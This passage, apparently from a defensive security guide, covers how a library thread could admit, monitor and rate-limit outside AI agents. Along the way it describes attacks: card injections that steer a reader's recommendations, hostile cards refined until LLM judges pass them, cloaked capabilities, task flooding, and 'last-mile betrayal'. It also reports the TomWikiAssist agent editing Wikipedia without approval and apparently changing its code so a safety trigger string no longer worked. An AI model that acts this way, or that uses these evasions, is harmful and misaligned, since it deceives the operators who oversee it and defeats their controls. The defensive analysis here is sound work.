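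Requiring a payment, a waiting period or a document check for each additional identity helps if the burden exceeds what the identity is worth to an attacker. Kibitz has an optional charge under which each agent must keep renewing a paid pass that lasts about a minute, so admitting fifty agents would cost fifty times as much as admitting one. According to the project's documentation, this feature still needs a live test on two devices. Honest visitors would also have to pay, and a reading group with no budget may give up at a price that a fraudster would accept as a business expense.

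Document checks make extra identities even harder to get, but people can lend or sell verified accounts, and fifty real people can follow one person's orders. Similar wording is weak evidence that two accounts have the same operator, because unrelated agents built on the same model often write alike.

### No test shows that a participant is an AI

A server receives text, timing and credentials. A person can produce all three with a script, either by pasting in a model's answers or by typing the text and letting the script sign it. Solving a puzzle faster than any human could shows that a program took part, but a person may still have chosen every word of the message that follows. Meunier and Major note that an unsigned request is no evidence of whether the sender is human or automated.

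Even an expert can tell little from the text of a message about who is behind it. In September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who each claimed to be an autonomous AI agent (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). When a reader asked whether people might be pretending to be agents, Schneier said this was possible and added, "Both of them read like AI speak."

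One of the emails reports a survey of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. The sender found 257 sites that required an application to join, eight of which included an instruction in the form that a person would ignore but a language model might obey. Nobody has confirmed these figures. Such an instruction catches only naive agents, and a person who wanted to pass as an AI could follow it.

The library may not need to know whether a model or a person wrote a message, because a hostile message does the same harm either way. The question matters more on a site such as Moltbook, which interests people partly because they believe the participants are agents. A participant's claim to run on a particular model is as hard to check as its claim to be an agent. Kibitz lets agents declare their model so that people in the room can decide what to share, but it does not verify the declaration.

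Labels depend on agents being honest, so it matters how operators treat those that declare themselves. In the other email to Schneier, the sender complains that websites refused it just as they refuse undeclared bots, which rewards concealment. In Kibitz, a participant that declares itself an agent can only read at first, while a human starts with full rights. An agent that got hold of a human's invitation would presumably get more access by not declaring itself.

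### The objection that identification ends anonymity

Some of the strongest criticism of Web Bot Auth came from within the IETF. The IETF's minutes (2025) of the group's November meeting in Montréal record so much disagreement that the chairs dropped the detailed proposals and went back to asking what problem the group was solving. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a consumer organisation's bot that checks what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. He also feared that well-resourced providers would get preferential access. Alissa Cooper expected commercial companies to manage, but worried about well-intentioned independent operators with little money.

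Showing verified names beside questions in a public thread would put off a library visitor who wants to ask about books on divorce or an illness. The library can reduce this harm by keeping the identity record private and showing readers a pseudonym, but the record would still exist.

A pseudonymous key would let the library recognise a returning visitor without learning or recording who it was. Pauly (2026) announced that another IETF group was considering a draft that would let a client include its public key in the request, with no name or domain attached. The library could also ban a key, but the banned visitor could make another for free.

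*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a scheme that aims to keep visitors anonymous while limiting how many identities each can have. An agent's operator registers with an organisation called an *anchor*, which might require a registered company, a domain or a payment of $100. The anchor issues a signed endorsement. The agent then gives the website a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the agent holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a tag that is the same each time the agent uses that endorsement at the site within a set period, so the site can refuse repeats. If the site accepts the proof, it issues an anonymous credential with a usage limit.

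The site can therefore cap each credential's use without knowing whose it is, but it cannot ban a particular agent, review its past conduct or link its visits. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an agent can collect several credentials if registration is easy. The anchor therefore has to be strict for the cap to be effective, and a strict anchor may again shut out small operators. They also think a small site cannot practically be its own anchor, because agents would not bother to register with it. The library would have to rely on a larger organisation's checks.

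According to their draft, the proposal has not yet had significant security analysis. The working group is still taking it seriously, and the IETF's agenda (2026) for July gave it 40 minutes, as much as the signature proposal. It is better suited to limiting a site's traffic than to a conversation, where the library may need to know that a follow-up question came from the same visitor. The library could assign each visitor a temporary name for one discussion, but a visitor it removed could return later without being recognized.

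### What the library knows about the reading group's agent

Suppose the reading group's agent posts its question about the eight novels in a signed request without a card, so the library doesn't have to check who published one. The library's server fetches the public key from the group's domain and finds that the signature is valid for both the request and the text of the question. The library now knows that someone with the group's private key signed this text. The group's web designer could have sent it if they kept a copy of that key.

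According to the message, the agent is acting for the group, but the signature doesn't prove that the group asked for anything. A librarian can check by phoning the organiser on a number already in the library's records. An attacker who stole the key would probably fail this check.

Shortly afterwards, an agent from another domain posts that it would like the same novel in March. The agent may belong to a second reader or to the same woman, and the library can't tell which from the two signatures. This hardly matters for a question about the catalogue, but for a loan the library can privately ask for a membership number to distinguish the readers, because its staff already check that each resident has only one.

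## Deciding which agents to admit

The library now has a valid signature from the reading group's agent, but it still has to decide whether to let the agent into the thread. It could refuse every agent it doesn't know, which would be safe but would defeat the purpose of the thread, or admit them all and rely entirely on later checks for security.

### Evidence, a policy and four outcomes

The library can draw on four kinds of evidence when deciding whether to admit an agent. The discovery card contains the publisher's description of the agent. The identity check links the request to a key or an account. The the agent's stated purpose may be a line on a registration form. The library's own record shows how the same identity behaved before. A newcomer has no record and may have no card, so the library often has only a key and a sentence of explanation, which, like the card's description, is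 free text from an unknown party.

A policy turns this evidence into one of four outcomes. The library's policy might treat four applicants like this:

| Applicant | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that has asked about books for a year without trouble | Admit | It has a good record and wants nothing new |
| The reading group's agent, a newcomer with a valid signature | Admit with restrictions | It may ask about the catalogue, but a librarian sees any request that would trigger an email |
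| An agent that wants to book the meeting room for its clients | Hold for a person | A booking affects other residents, and the library doesn't know who the clients are |
| An agent with a key that the library suspended last week | Refuse | The library hasn't yet settled the earlier problem |

Whether to admit an agent depends on what it could do as well as how suspicious it looks. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is hostile, *H* the harm it would do if it were, and *B* the benefit of admitting a harmless one. On average, admission is worthwhile if *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*. The library can rarely estimate *p* well, but it has a lot of control over *H*. For example, it can admit a doubtful applicant if it limits the applicant to questions about the catalogue, and reject the same applicant if it asks to trigger emails. These restrictions are less effective against an agent that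 is trying to influence what the library's agent tells readers, because it can do that just by asking questions.

### How SECCARD checks a card

Software can do part of the review. SECCARD, the validator Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built to detect their ten card manipulations, runs three checks on a card.

The first compares the card with the A2A format and discards it if any of the eight required fields is missing. This removes error pages and broken files but does little against an attacker, who can easily write a card in the correct format.

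The second check applies fixed rules, without a language model. The software collects all the text in the card and replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters, so that a disguised word still matches the rules. It then looks for seven kinds of warning sign:

- commands aimed at the agent or safety checker that reads the card;
- superlatives and unsupported performance figures;
- mentions of risky abilities, such as reading credentials or transferring money;
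- suspicious web addresses, including addresses inside a private network;
- invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of the text;
- unusually long descriptions;
- skills that share little vocabulary with the agent's description.

Each sign adds to a severity score. A total below 3 makes the card benign, 3 to 7 makes it suspicious, and 8 or more makes it malicious. One weak sign therefore leaves a card benign, but several can add up to a worse rating. An injection can't influence these rules because no model interprets the text, but the rules also can't distinguish true boasts from false ones.

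The third check uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge reads the card's name, description, provider, web addresses and skills, and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. It has no tools, memory or earlier conversation, so an injection that takes control of it can't send an email or reach the hosted agent. The injection can still make the judge label a malicious card benign, which may be enough to get the agent admitted.

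Before the judge sees the card, the software marks where the untrusted text begins and ends and cuts the text off at 6 kilobytes. Over 95% of the 310 cards in the researchers' survey fit within that limit. The judge doesn't see anything past the limit, so a library that later shows the card to its own agent should show only the part the judge read.

The cryptocurrency card from the survey shows why the researchers wanted both kinds of check. The fixed rules rated it suspicious because of its superlatives and precise accuracy figure. The judge models rated it malicious because one sentence told the reader which agent to recommend.

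SECCARD produces labels, and the operator decides which agents to admit. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mention that the operator could let benign cards through and hold the rest for further review.

### How many hostile cards the judge catches

The published accuracy figures are for the judge alone, so they don't measure how well the three checks work together. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models as the judge, and GPT-5.5 did best overall.

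One test used 60 benign cards from the survey and ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. GPT-5.5 flagged 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. With so few originals, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

The 310 real cards were harder. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 cards that the two human readers had called suspicious or malicious, a recall of 89.3%. It also flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards, or 5.0%. The readers had called only one of the 28 malicious, so recall here mostly measures how often the model agreed with them about which sales talk was suspicious.

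For a third test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 hostile cards from scratch, with attacks that ranged from obvious to subtle. Every judge had the same cards and instructions, but recall ranged from 25.8% for Mistral Nemo to 92.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the cards designed to improve their own ranking, while Mistral Nemo and Phi-4 each caught 17%. The set contained no benign cards, so it can't be used to measure false-positive rates.

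Mistral Nemo, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, open models that the researchers ran on one GPU, had the three lowest scores. A small library might prefer such a model because it costs little and keeps applications on the library's own machine, but these results suggest that its check would be much weaker. The check might also be slower, since Phi-4 took almost 17 seconds per card and GPT-5.5 took less than five.

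The researchers fixed all the test cards in advance. A real attacker could privately try a card on several well-known models and rewrite it until they all passed it. None of the three tests measures how well the judge would handle a card refined this way.

### Why most flagged applicants would be harmless

Suppose 1,000 agents apply to the library's thread, 10 of them are hostile, and GPT-5.5 does as well on their cards as it did on the 310 real ones. It would catch about 9 of the 10 hostile agents (89.3%) and flag about 50 of the 990 harmless ones (5.0%), so only about 15% of the agents it flagged would be hostile.

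In the survey itself, 64% of the cards that GPT-5.5 flagged were ones the readers also distrusted. The judge is the same in both cases, but 9% of the surveyed cards were suspicious or malicious, compared with 1% of the library's imagined applicants. In general, if a fraction *p* of applicants is hostile, the judge has recall *r* and its false-positive rate is *f*, then the hostile share of those it flags is

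*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only one applicant in 1,000 were hostile, the share would fall to about 2%.

The choice of judge matters just as much. The table applies the results that four of the judges got on the real cards to the same 1,000 applicants.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Hostile agents caught, of 10 | Harmless agents flagged, of 990 | Hostile share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
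| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 8 | 7 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 10 | 256 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 10 | 452 | 2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 misses no attacks, but staff would have to review more than 450 applications to find ten hostile ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they would review only about 15. However, that model caught just 68.8% of the deliberately altered cards in the first test, so it might miss more attacks.

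With GPT-5.5, a librarian who spent ten minutes on each flagged agent would need nearly ten hours to clear the queue. Five or six of every seven applications would be harmless, and after a few dozen of those the librarian could easily start approving by habit. The librarian would also be reading the same card as the judge, so to add anything they would need evidence the judge didn't have, such as information from the group's website or a phone call to the organiser. Software that showed which sentence caused the flag would save time.

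A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse an agent automatically, because the library would turn away between five and six harmless agents for every hostile one. By the rule given earlier, admitting a flagged agent is still worthwhile on average if the harm a hostile one could do is less than about five and a half times the benefit of a harmless one. That may well be true of agents that can only ask about the catalogue. The library could admit flagged agents on those terms without a staff review, and keep the librarian's time for agents that want to do more.

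About 942 of the 1,000 agents would pass unflagged, and about one of those would be hostile, so a pass lowers the chance that an agent is hostile from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 900. This assumes that a hostile agent's card looks hostile to a careful reader, but an attacker can publish an ordinary card.

### Harmless cards with harmful agents behind them

In capability cloaking, an agent has one or more functions that its card doesn't declare, so a reviewer who reads only the card won't know about them.

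Li and colleagues tested this by adding one cloaked agent to an otherwise honest system and giving the system ordinary tasks. The attack succeeded in every trial. The system's score on the ordinary tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

The perfect success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted the attack as successful whenever the system remained unaware of the cloaked agent, and the system was built from sample code meant to demonstrate A2A. The result shows that agents following the protocol don't notice cloaking by themselves, but a monitor built to look for it might still work. The lost performance is more worrying, because one agent with an acceptable card can spoil work unrelated to an attack.

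In that experiment, the cloaked agent did jobs for others. A visitor to the library's thread mostly asks questions, so it may hide what it does with the answers. An agent that claims to look up books could also be recording which residents asked about debt or illness. No review by the library could detect this, because it would happen on the agent owner's server. The library can only compare the agent's stated purpose with the messages it sends.

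Li and colleagues suggest automating that comparison with software that flags behaviour inconsistent with the card. They also propose *capability attestation*, in which an agent supplies cryptographic evidence of what it can do. They describe this as a feature that a more secure version of A2A could include, so for now a library would have to rely on watching what visiting agents do.

### Trial periods, and how Wikipedia approves bots

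One way to learn about an agent's conduct is to admit it on probation, with few powers at first and more after a period of good behaviour. Wikipedia's volunteers have long done this with bots, programs that edit the encyclopedia automatically.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, a bot's operator files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work, and must show that the bot is harmless and useful and that the community wants the task done. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of editors with programming experience, then usually authorises a short trial. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes while other editors comment. The group can then approve the task, decline it or extend the trial.

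Approval covers one task. A bot approved to remove deleted categories from articles needs a new approval before it removes deleted files, though its operator can fix small faults without asking. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless the group has explicitly allowed more, and during a trial it must run slowly enough for people to review its work. The bot has its own account, marked as automated, and the account's page names the operator, who must repair any damage. The approval lapses if neither the bot nor its operator is active for two years.

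Much of this would suit the library. It could approve the reading group's agent for catalogue questions and require it to apply again before booking the meeting room. The policy also quotes an editor who compares an approval to a driving licence, which doesn't entitle the holder to speed.

The library can learn less from a trial of a language-model agent than Wikipedia can from a trial of a bot. A traditional bot repeats one narrow job, so its first hundred edits are a fair sample of the next thousand. A language-model agent may later send a message unlike any it sent during the trial. Even if its behaviour were steady, a short trial would prove little, because an agent that misbehaves in one message out of ten has about a 4% chance of sending 30 harmless ones in a row.

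A patient attacker can pass any trial by behaving well until it ends. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds trust over time and breaks it when the stakes are highest. They recommend that a person approve irreversible or high-value transactions. The library could therefore let an agent with a good record ask more catalogue questions, but shouldn't let it email every librarian without review.

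Reviewers can fail too. *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, describes a trial in which anyone who claimed suitable experience could join the bot approvals group. Wikipedia ended the trial in February 2008, after a self-nominated member rushed through a bot that broke the policy. In May 2007, before the trial began, an editor had tried to get the group's page deleted, arguing that it had created a large, self-enforcing bureaucracy. An operator who lets trusted visitors help with admissions may face both hasty approvals and bureaucracy.

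### Agents that don't apply

Wikipedia's approval process can only review bots whose operators apply. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles and creating new ones, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated. The account then admitted to being an AI agent, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running unapproved bot scripts, and quotes a post on the agent's blog: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair."

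So the editors caught this agent by reading its output, after the application process had missed it. The agent helped by answering their questions openly. Later that month, editors reported a second suspected agent that ignored warnings and connected through residential internet addresses, which make a program's traffic look like it comes from an ordinary household. The Wikipedian points out that an agent can also edit at a human pace, so rules aimed at fast, high-volume bots don't catch it.

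The library has the same weakness if people can post in its thread through a web page without review, because an agent that expects to be refused can use that page instead. The simplest remedy is to base restrictions on what a participant wants to do. If a librarian reviews every newcomer's request that would trigger an email, it doesn't matter much whether the newcomer is a person or an agent.

### Noticing when an approved agent has changed

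A reviewer approves an agent based on its card, but the agent's owner can change the card afterwards, and so can anyone who breaks into the owner's website. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave cards that change over time to future research.

Changes to the card itself are easy to detect. When the card is reviewed, the library saves a copy and a digest of it. It later downloads the card again, perhaps once a day, and compares the digests. A new logo doesn't matter, but the card should go back to the reviewer if it has a new skill, a rewritten description or a different address for messages, even if its signature is valid.

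A server can also return one card to the reviewer's software and another to everyone else. The library can avoid this by having its agent use only the saved copy.

Comparing digests won't reveal changes that leave the card the same. The owner can switch models, rewrite the agent's instructions or add tools without changing the card, and the documentation page it links to can also change. An expiry date on the approval limits how long such a change can go unexamined, although the next review may miss it too. The other source of evidence is what the agent does in the thread.

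### Monitoring and removal

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) proposes monitoring a shared conversation with separate "sentinel" agents. These look for injections, leaks of private data and suspicious patterns across several participants, and report to a coordinator that can isolate a participant or revoke its access.

A sentinel that every message must pass through can block a hostile one before anyone reads it, but it adds a delay, and the whole thread may stop if it fails. A sentinel that only monitors the thread adds no delay and can still detect several agents pushing the same claim, but it raises the alarm after the other participants have already received the message. A library that holds replies for a few seconds before publishing them could route every message through the sentinel without annoying many readers.

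Gosmar and Dahl tried the idea in a simulated travel-planning conversation with 162 synthetic attacks, and report that the sentinels detected them. They also state that no complete implementation exists. An operator can't infer from success against synthetic attacks how often the sentinels would interrupt harmless visitors, and false alarms are a bigger problem here than at admission. If one message in 10,000 is hostile and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A monitor like that can reasonably delay a message or refer it to a librarian, but it shouldn't expel anyone by itself.

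Kibitz, the system for shared online rooms, lets a room's host widen or withdraw an agent's permissions at any time during the conversation. The agent's own software blocks messages the agent doesn't have permission to send. The room's software checks permission again before delivering a message and records the attempt in a log for the host. The second check matters more because a hostile owner can rewrite the agent's software to remove the first.

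A control that depends on the agent can stop working, as the TomWikiAssist case shows. An editor posted a string designed to trigger a safety feature in agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, and the agent went silent. When it returned days later, another editor tried the string again and it had no effect. The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence of a change to the agent's code between the two attempts. The block on the agent's account, which Wikipedia's servers enforced, continued to work.

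To remove an agent, the library rejects its key or token at the server and cancels any tasks it left open. A librarian should also check the agent's recent requests, since an email or a booking request may still be waiting. The library should then try to contact the principal. If the reading group's agent picked up an injection from a web page, the group is a victim and will want the agent back once its owner has fixed it, so a suspension followed by a new review is better than a permanent ban.

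Some removals will be mistakes. Wikipedia's bot policy lets any administrator block a malfunctioning bot at once, and provides a public noticeboard where editors can appeal a refusal or ask for a review of an approval. The outcome may be a revoked approval or extra conditions, such as a lower speed. Separating the block from the review works well because only the block is urgent.

### Shared rules and open settings

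How strict the policy should be also depends on what the participants have already agreed to. A framework that Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, published in August 2026, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations run their own agents and have all accepted the same rules. In an *open environment*, no central body governs the participants, although some may follow voluntary standards.

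If 20 libraries agreed to let their lending agents talk to each other, they would have federated governance. Membership would then count in an applicant's favor, because a member has signed the agreement and the other libraries know how to contact it. According to Reid and colleagues, such an agreement can provide standards of conduct, a procedure for disputes, definitions of important terms and joint security tests. The shared system can enforce message formats, restrict agents to monitored channels and record how each one has behaved. A library in the group could admit another member's agent automatically for ordinary loans and spend its time on unusual requests.

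Membership wouldn't make the messages safe. One library still couldn't inspect another's agent, and an injection could spread from one member to the next. Honest agents could also misunderstand each other. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "authorised", which may mean something different in each organisation. The library would still need to check messages and limit what each agent can do.

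The public thread is an open environment where, according to the framework, trust between principals is "verified or absent" and the default is to contain and verify every interaction. Nobody guarantees that a stranger will keep its promise to follow the rules. A reputation system helps only if identities last, and a visitor with a bad reputation can usually start again with a new key. The library therefore has little to gain from a longer questionnaire and more to gain from terms that would be tolerable if the newcomer turned out to be hostile, such as no access to private data and no action that staff can't undo.

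Reid and colleagues analyze risks and controls in their framework, but they don't prescribe particular controls, claim that their list is complete, or test whether operators who follow the framework suffer fewer attacks. Their clearest practical warning is that operators can misjudge their own setting. A company may build a customer-service agent for people and treat it as an internal system. Once a customer sends an AI assistant to talk to it, an agent that the company doesn't govern has joined the conversation, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

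## Limiting messages, turns and cost

An admitted agent can cause trouble for the library without being hostile. A person has to read each answer from the library's agent and type the next question, which limits how much they ask, but an external agent can reply within seconds, day and night. Each answer also costs the library money because its agent runs a language model to write it, while a visitor can send prepared text from a script for almost nothing.

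### Agents that keep answering each other

Suppose the library's agent answers every message and ends each reply by offering more help. The reading group's agent thanks it, which counts as a new message, so the library's agent answers again. The two could continue like this for hours. An injection filter wouldn't stop them, since none of the messages is hostile.

An agent's harness often calls the model whenever a message arrives, and the model usually replies, so two agents can keep answering each other in a loop that a person would end by not replying. The operator can give the hosted agent the option of sending nothing, though the model won't always use it. Closing the A2A task doesn't end the loop either, because the visitor can open a new task under the same context identifier.

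A cap that the server enforces is more reliable. For example, once the agent has answered 20 of a visitor's messages in a day, the server could stop passing on that visitor's messages until a librarian has looked at the exchange. The server has to keep the count itself, since a visitor could reset any counter it sent with its messages. Loops can also run through several agents. The library's agent might answer one visitor, whose next post prompts a second visitor to ask the library's agent something else. Each visitor's count then rises slowly, so the thread needs its own cap.

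### The token bucket

Servers often limit messages with a rule called the *token bucket*. Its tokens are permits to send a message, not the tokens that a language model processes. Each account has a bucket that holds at most *B* permits, and each message uses one. New permits arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the message.

The server needs to store only two numbers for each account: how many permits the account had left and when the server last checked. When a message arrives, the server adds the permits earned since then, up to a total of *B*, and removes one if any remain.

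An account starts any period of length *T* with at most *B* permits and earns at most *rT* more, so it can send at most *B* + *rT* messages. If the library sets *B* to 5 and adds a permit every two minutes, an account can send at most 5 + 30 = 35 messages in an hour. The reading group's agent could ask five questions in quick succession, which leaves room for follow-ups, and then one every two minutes.

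A limit of 35 messages per clock hour would be weaker than the token bucket. A visitor could send 35 messages just before the hour and 35 just after it, for a total of 70 within two minutes. The token bucket would allow six in that time.

Each account has its own bucket, so a Sybil attack multiplies the number of messages one party can send. With 88 accounts, that party could send 88 × 35 = 3,080 messages in an hour. To hold all 88 accounts to a combined 35 messages in an hour, the library would have to limit each one to about one message every two and a half hours, which would make the thread useless to honest visitors.

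The bucket also slows a reply loop but doesn't end it. At one message every two minutes, the reading group's agent could still send the library's agent about 720 thank-you messages a day.

### Why long threads are expensive

The cost of an answer depends on how much text the model reads to write it. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the earlier messages whenever the hosted agent needs them.

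Suppose each turn, made up of a question and its answer, adds *m* tokens to the thread. The model reads about *m* tokens on the first turn, 2*m* on the second and *nm* on turn *n*. The total is

*m*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *m* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

At 500 tokens per turn, the model reads about 2.5 million tokens over 100 turns, although the thread contains only 50,000. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The last column of the table shows how much the model would read if the harness gave it only the ten most recent turns.

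| Turns | Tokens in the thread | Tokens read, whole thread each time | Tokens read, last ten turns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| 50 | 25,000 | 637,500 | 227,500 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2,525,000 | 477,500 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 10,050,000 | 977,500 |

The real total may be higher. If the agent calls its model three times for each answer, perhaps to search the catalogue and check the result, it reads the thread about three times per turn. Many model providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier input, but the amount of text still grows in the same way.

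Showing the model only recent turns keeps the cost down but lets visitors push each other's messages out of the agent's view. With a ten-turn window and five permits per account, two accounts could displace everyone else's messages in one burst. The harness could instead give the agent only its earlier exchanges with the visitor it is answering. Other visitors then couldn't displace those messages or make the answer more expensive, but the agent couldn't follow a discussion among several participants.

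### Choosing what to limit

The library can apply a limit to an account, a principal, a thread or the amount of money spent.

| Limit applies to | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each account | One busy or faulty visitor | One party opens many accounts |
| Each principal | All accounts that the library can link to one person or organisation | The library doesn't know that two accounts are linked, or thousands of residents share one company's identifier |
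| Each thread | The length of a conversation and the cost of rereading it | One visitor uses up the allowance and shuts out the rest |
| Money spent | The library's total bill | An attacker spends the budget, and the agent stops answering everyone |

Limits on individual visitors fail if an attacker has enough accounts. Shared limits hold no matter how many accounts the attacker has, but the attacker can use them up and block other people. Combining the two reduces both problems. For example, the library could accept 500 messages an hour in total, with at most 200 of them from newcomers combined. An attacker with 88 new accounts would then get at most 200 messages through instead of 3,080, and visitors with a good record would still have 300. Honest newcomers would have to compete with the attacker for the 200.

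Operators usually enforce these limits in a *gateway*, a server that checks traffic before it reaches the agent. The A2A Project's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends a gateway for agents open to outside organisations.

A gateway can easily count messages, but measuring their cost is harder. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy*, the manual for one commercial product, describes a gateway that counts the language-model tokens in each request and response. Once a key has used up its budget, the gateway blocks it until the current time window ends. But the gateway can count only the text that passes through it, which in the 100-turn thread would be 50,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of what the model reads.

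A budget in money can be even more misleading. According to API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets*, the company's gateway can reject a visitor's A2A calls once the budget for its key has run out. But A2A messages don't include the agent's model usage, so the gateway records each call's cost as zero, and a visitor who only made A2A calls would never exhaust the budget.

The library can avoid this because it runs the hosted agent itself. Its harness can take the usage figures from the model provider and charge them to the account that sent the question. The library can't know the full cost until the agent has finished, so it should also cap the length of each answer and the number of model calls used to produce it.

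The host could pass the cost on to visitors, which would make flooding the thread expensive, but it would need a separate payment system. Ghumare lists payment among the things that A2A leaves to other protocols.

### Telling a visitor to slow down

When a server refuses a message, its response should specify when to try again. Otherwise a badly written client may retry immediately and repeatedly. HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, uses status code 429, "Too Many Requests", when a client has exceeded its limit. Code 503 means that the server is temporarily unable to handle the request, whoever sent it. With either code, the server can add a `Retry-After` header that gives the waiting time.

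Some hosts of A2A agents add their own error codes. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, returns HTTP status 429 with the code −32053 and a message that the visitor has exceeded the rate limit. It uses the same code and message whether the visitor is sending requests too quickly or has exceeded a service quota, so the visitor's software can't tell from them whether to wait a few seconds or ask someone to raise the quota.

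A visitor would do better to learn the limit before reaching it. Polli, Martinez and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two standard headers that a server can attach to any response, including a successful one. If the library allowed ten questions a day, an answer might arrive with these lines:

```
RateLimit-Policy: "daily";q=10;w=86400
RateLimit: "daily";r=3;t=18000
```

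The first line gives the policy, a quota of ten requests every 86,400 seconds (one day). The second shows that the visitor has three requests left for the next 18,000 seconds (five hours). The discovery card has no standard place for this limit, but a visitor could learn it from these headers in the first answer.

The server can add a *partition key*, a label for the allowance that the request used. The key would help a company whose assistant serves many residents, if the library gave each resident a separate allowance. The server can also give a reason for a refusal: the visitor exceeded its quota, the server has less capacity than usual, or the pattern of requests looks abnormal.

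The proposal defines units for requests, bytes of content and simultaneous requests. It has none for language-model tokens or money, which matter most to the operator of a hosted agent. Developers could register more units, however.

These headers are only hints. A visitor can ignore them, and a server can refuse a request even if the visitor has quota left. Polli and colleagues also warn against revealing capacity figures that an attacker could use to overload the server. They suggest varying reset times slightly, because if every allowance resets at midnight, many waiting agents may return at once. A token bucket mostly avoids this problem, because each account's permits return gradually.

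A visiting agent needs protection too. A faulty or hostile server could announce a quota so large that the agent wastes its own resources, or a wait of several weeks that keeps it away. Polli and colleagues advise clients to set their own upper limits on the quotas and waits they accept.

The headers are not yet a standard. Polli and colleagues published the eleventh revision of their draft on 23 May 2026, and it expires on 24 November unless they replace it. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, thought the previous revision's design seemed sound but marked it "Not Ready", mainly because of many small problems. Websites already use similar headers, but the same header can give seconds on one site and milliseconds or a date on another.

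### Unfinished tasks and circular requests

An attacker can also exhaust a system without sending many messages. Li and colleagues' A2ASecBench, a benchmark of systems built from A2A sample code, includes two such attacks.

*Half-open task flooding* exploits tasks that wait for information. If a visitor asks to reserve a book without naming it, the agent may put the task in the "input required" state and ask for the title. An attacker starts many such tasks and never answers, so they take up server space that others could use. Li and colleagues compare this to SYN flooding, an old attack that opens many network connections to a server and leaves them half-finished. They counted their attack as successful if the number of waiting tasks passed a set threshold and disrupted the service.

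In *cycle overflow*, a request makes the agents' tasks depend on each other. One agent passes its work to a second for improvement, the second passes it back, and neither produces a final result. The attack counted as successful if the agents kept passing the work around until the system ran out of time or steps.

Both attacks succeeded in every trial. The researchers then added NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. It stopped few of the floods and about 30% of the circular requests.

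| Attack | Success without the guardrail | With it, travel | With it, healthcare | With it, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-open task flooding | 100% | 91% | 85% | 90% |
| Cycle overflow | 100% | 66% | 73% | 70% |

The guardrail was poorly placed to do better because Li and colleagues put it between the user and the front end, where it could read the user's text but not the messages between agents or the number of waiting tasks. A single request that leaves out a book's title is harmless, and it looks like an attack only when the same visitor has sent many like it. The researchers similarly conclude that such guardrails aren't designed to track the states of tasks.

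Any system with no cap on waiting tasks will fill up if someone keeps adding them, so the perfect success rates are weak evidence of how a well-run service would fare. Cycle overflow also succeeded in every trial on systems built with LangGraph (a toolkit for connecting agents) and the Agent Network Protocol, so switching from A2A to either wouldn't solve the problem.

Li and colleagues propose three remedies: a quota on unfinished tasks for each principal, a maximum depth for tasks that create other tasks, and a check for circular dependencies. They did not test them. The quota is necessary because a rate limit controls how fast tasks arrive but not how many stay open. With the library's token bucket, one account could start 5 + 30 × 24 = 725 tasks in a day and leave them all open. If the server closed every task that had waited ten minutes, the same account could never have more than 5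 + 5 = 10 waiting. The 88 accounts could still have 880 waiting between them, so the library also needs a cap on the total.

A short time limit doesn't suit tasks waiting for a person's consent, because the reading group's organiser may take a day to see the request. The library should allow more time for these tasks but count them towards the visitor's quota. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 lets clients list their own tasks by state, so an honest visitor that reaches the quota can find the tasks it forgot and answer or cancel them.

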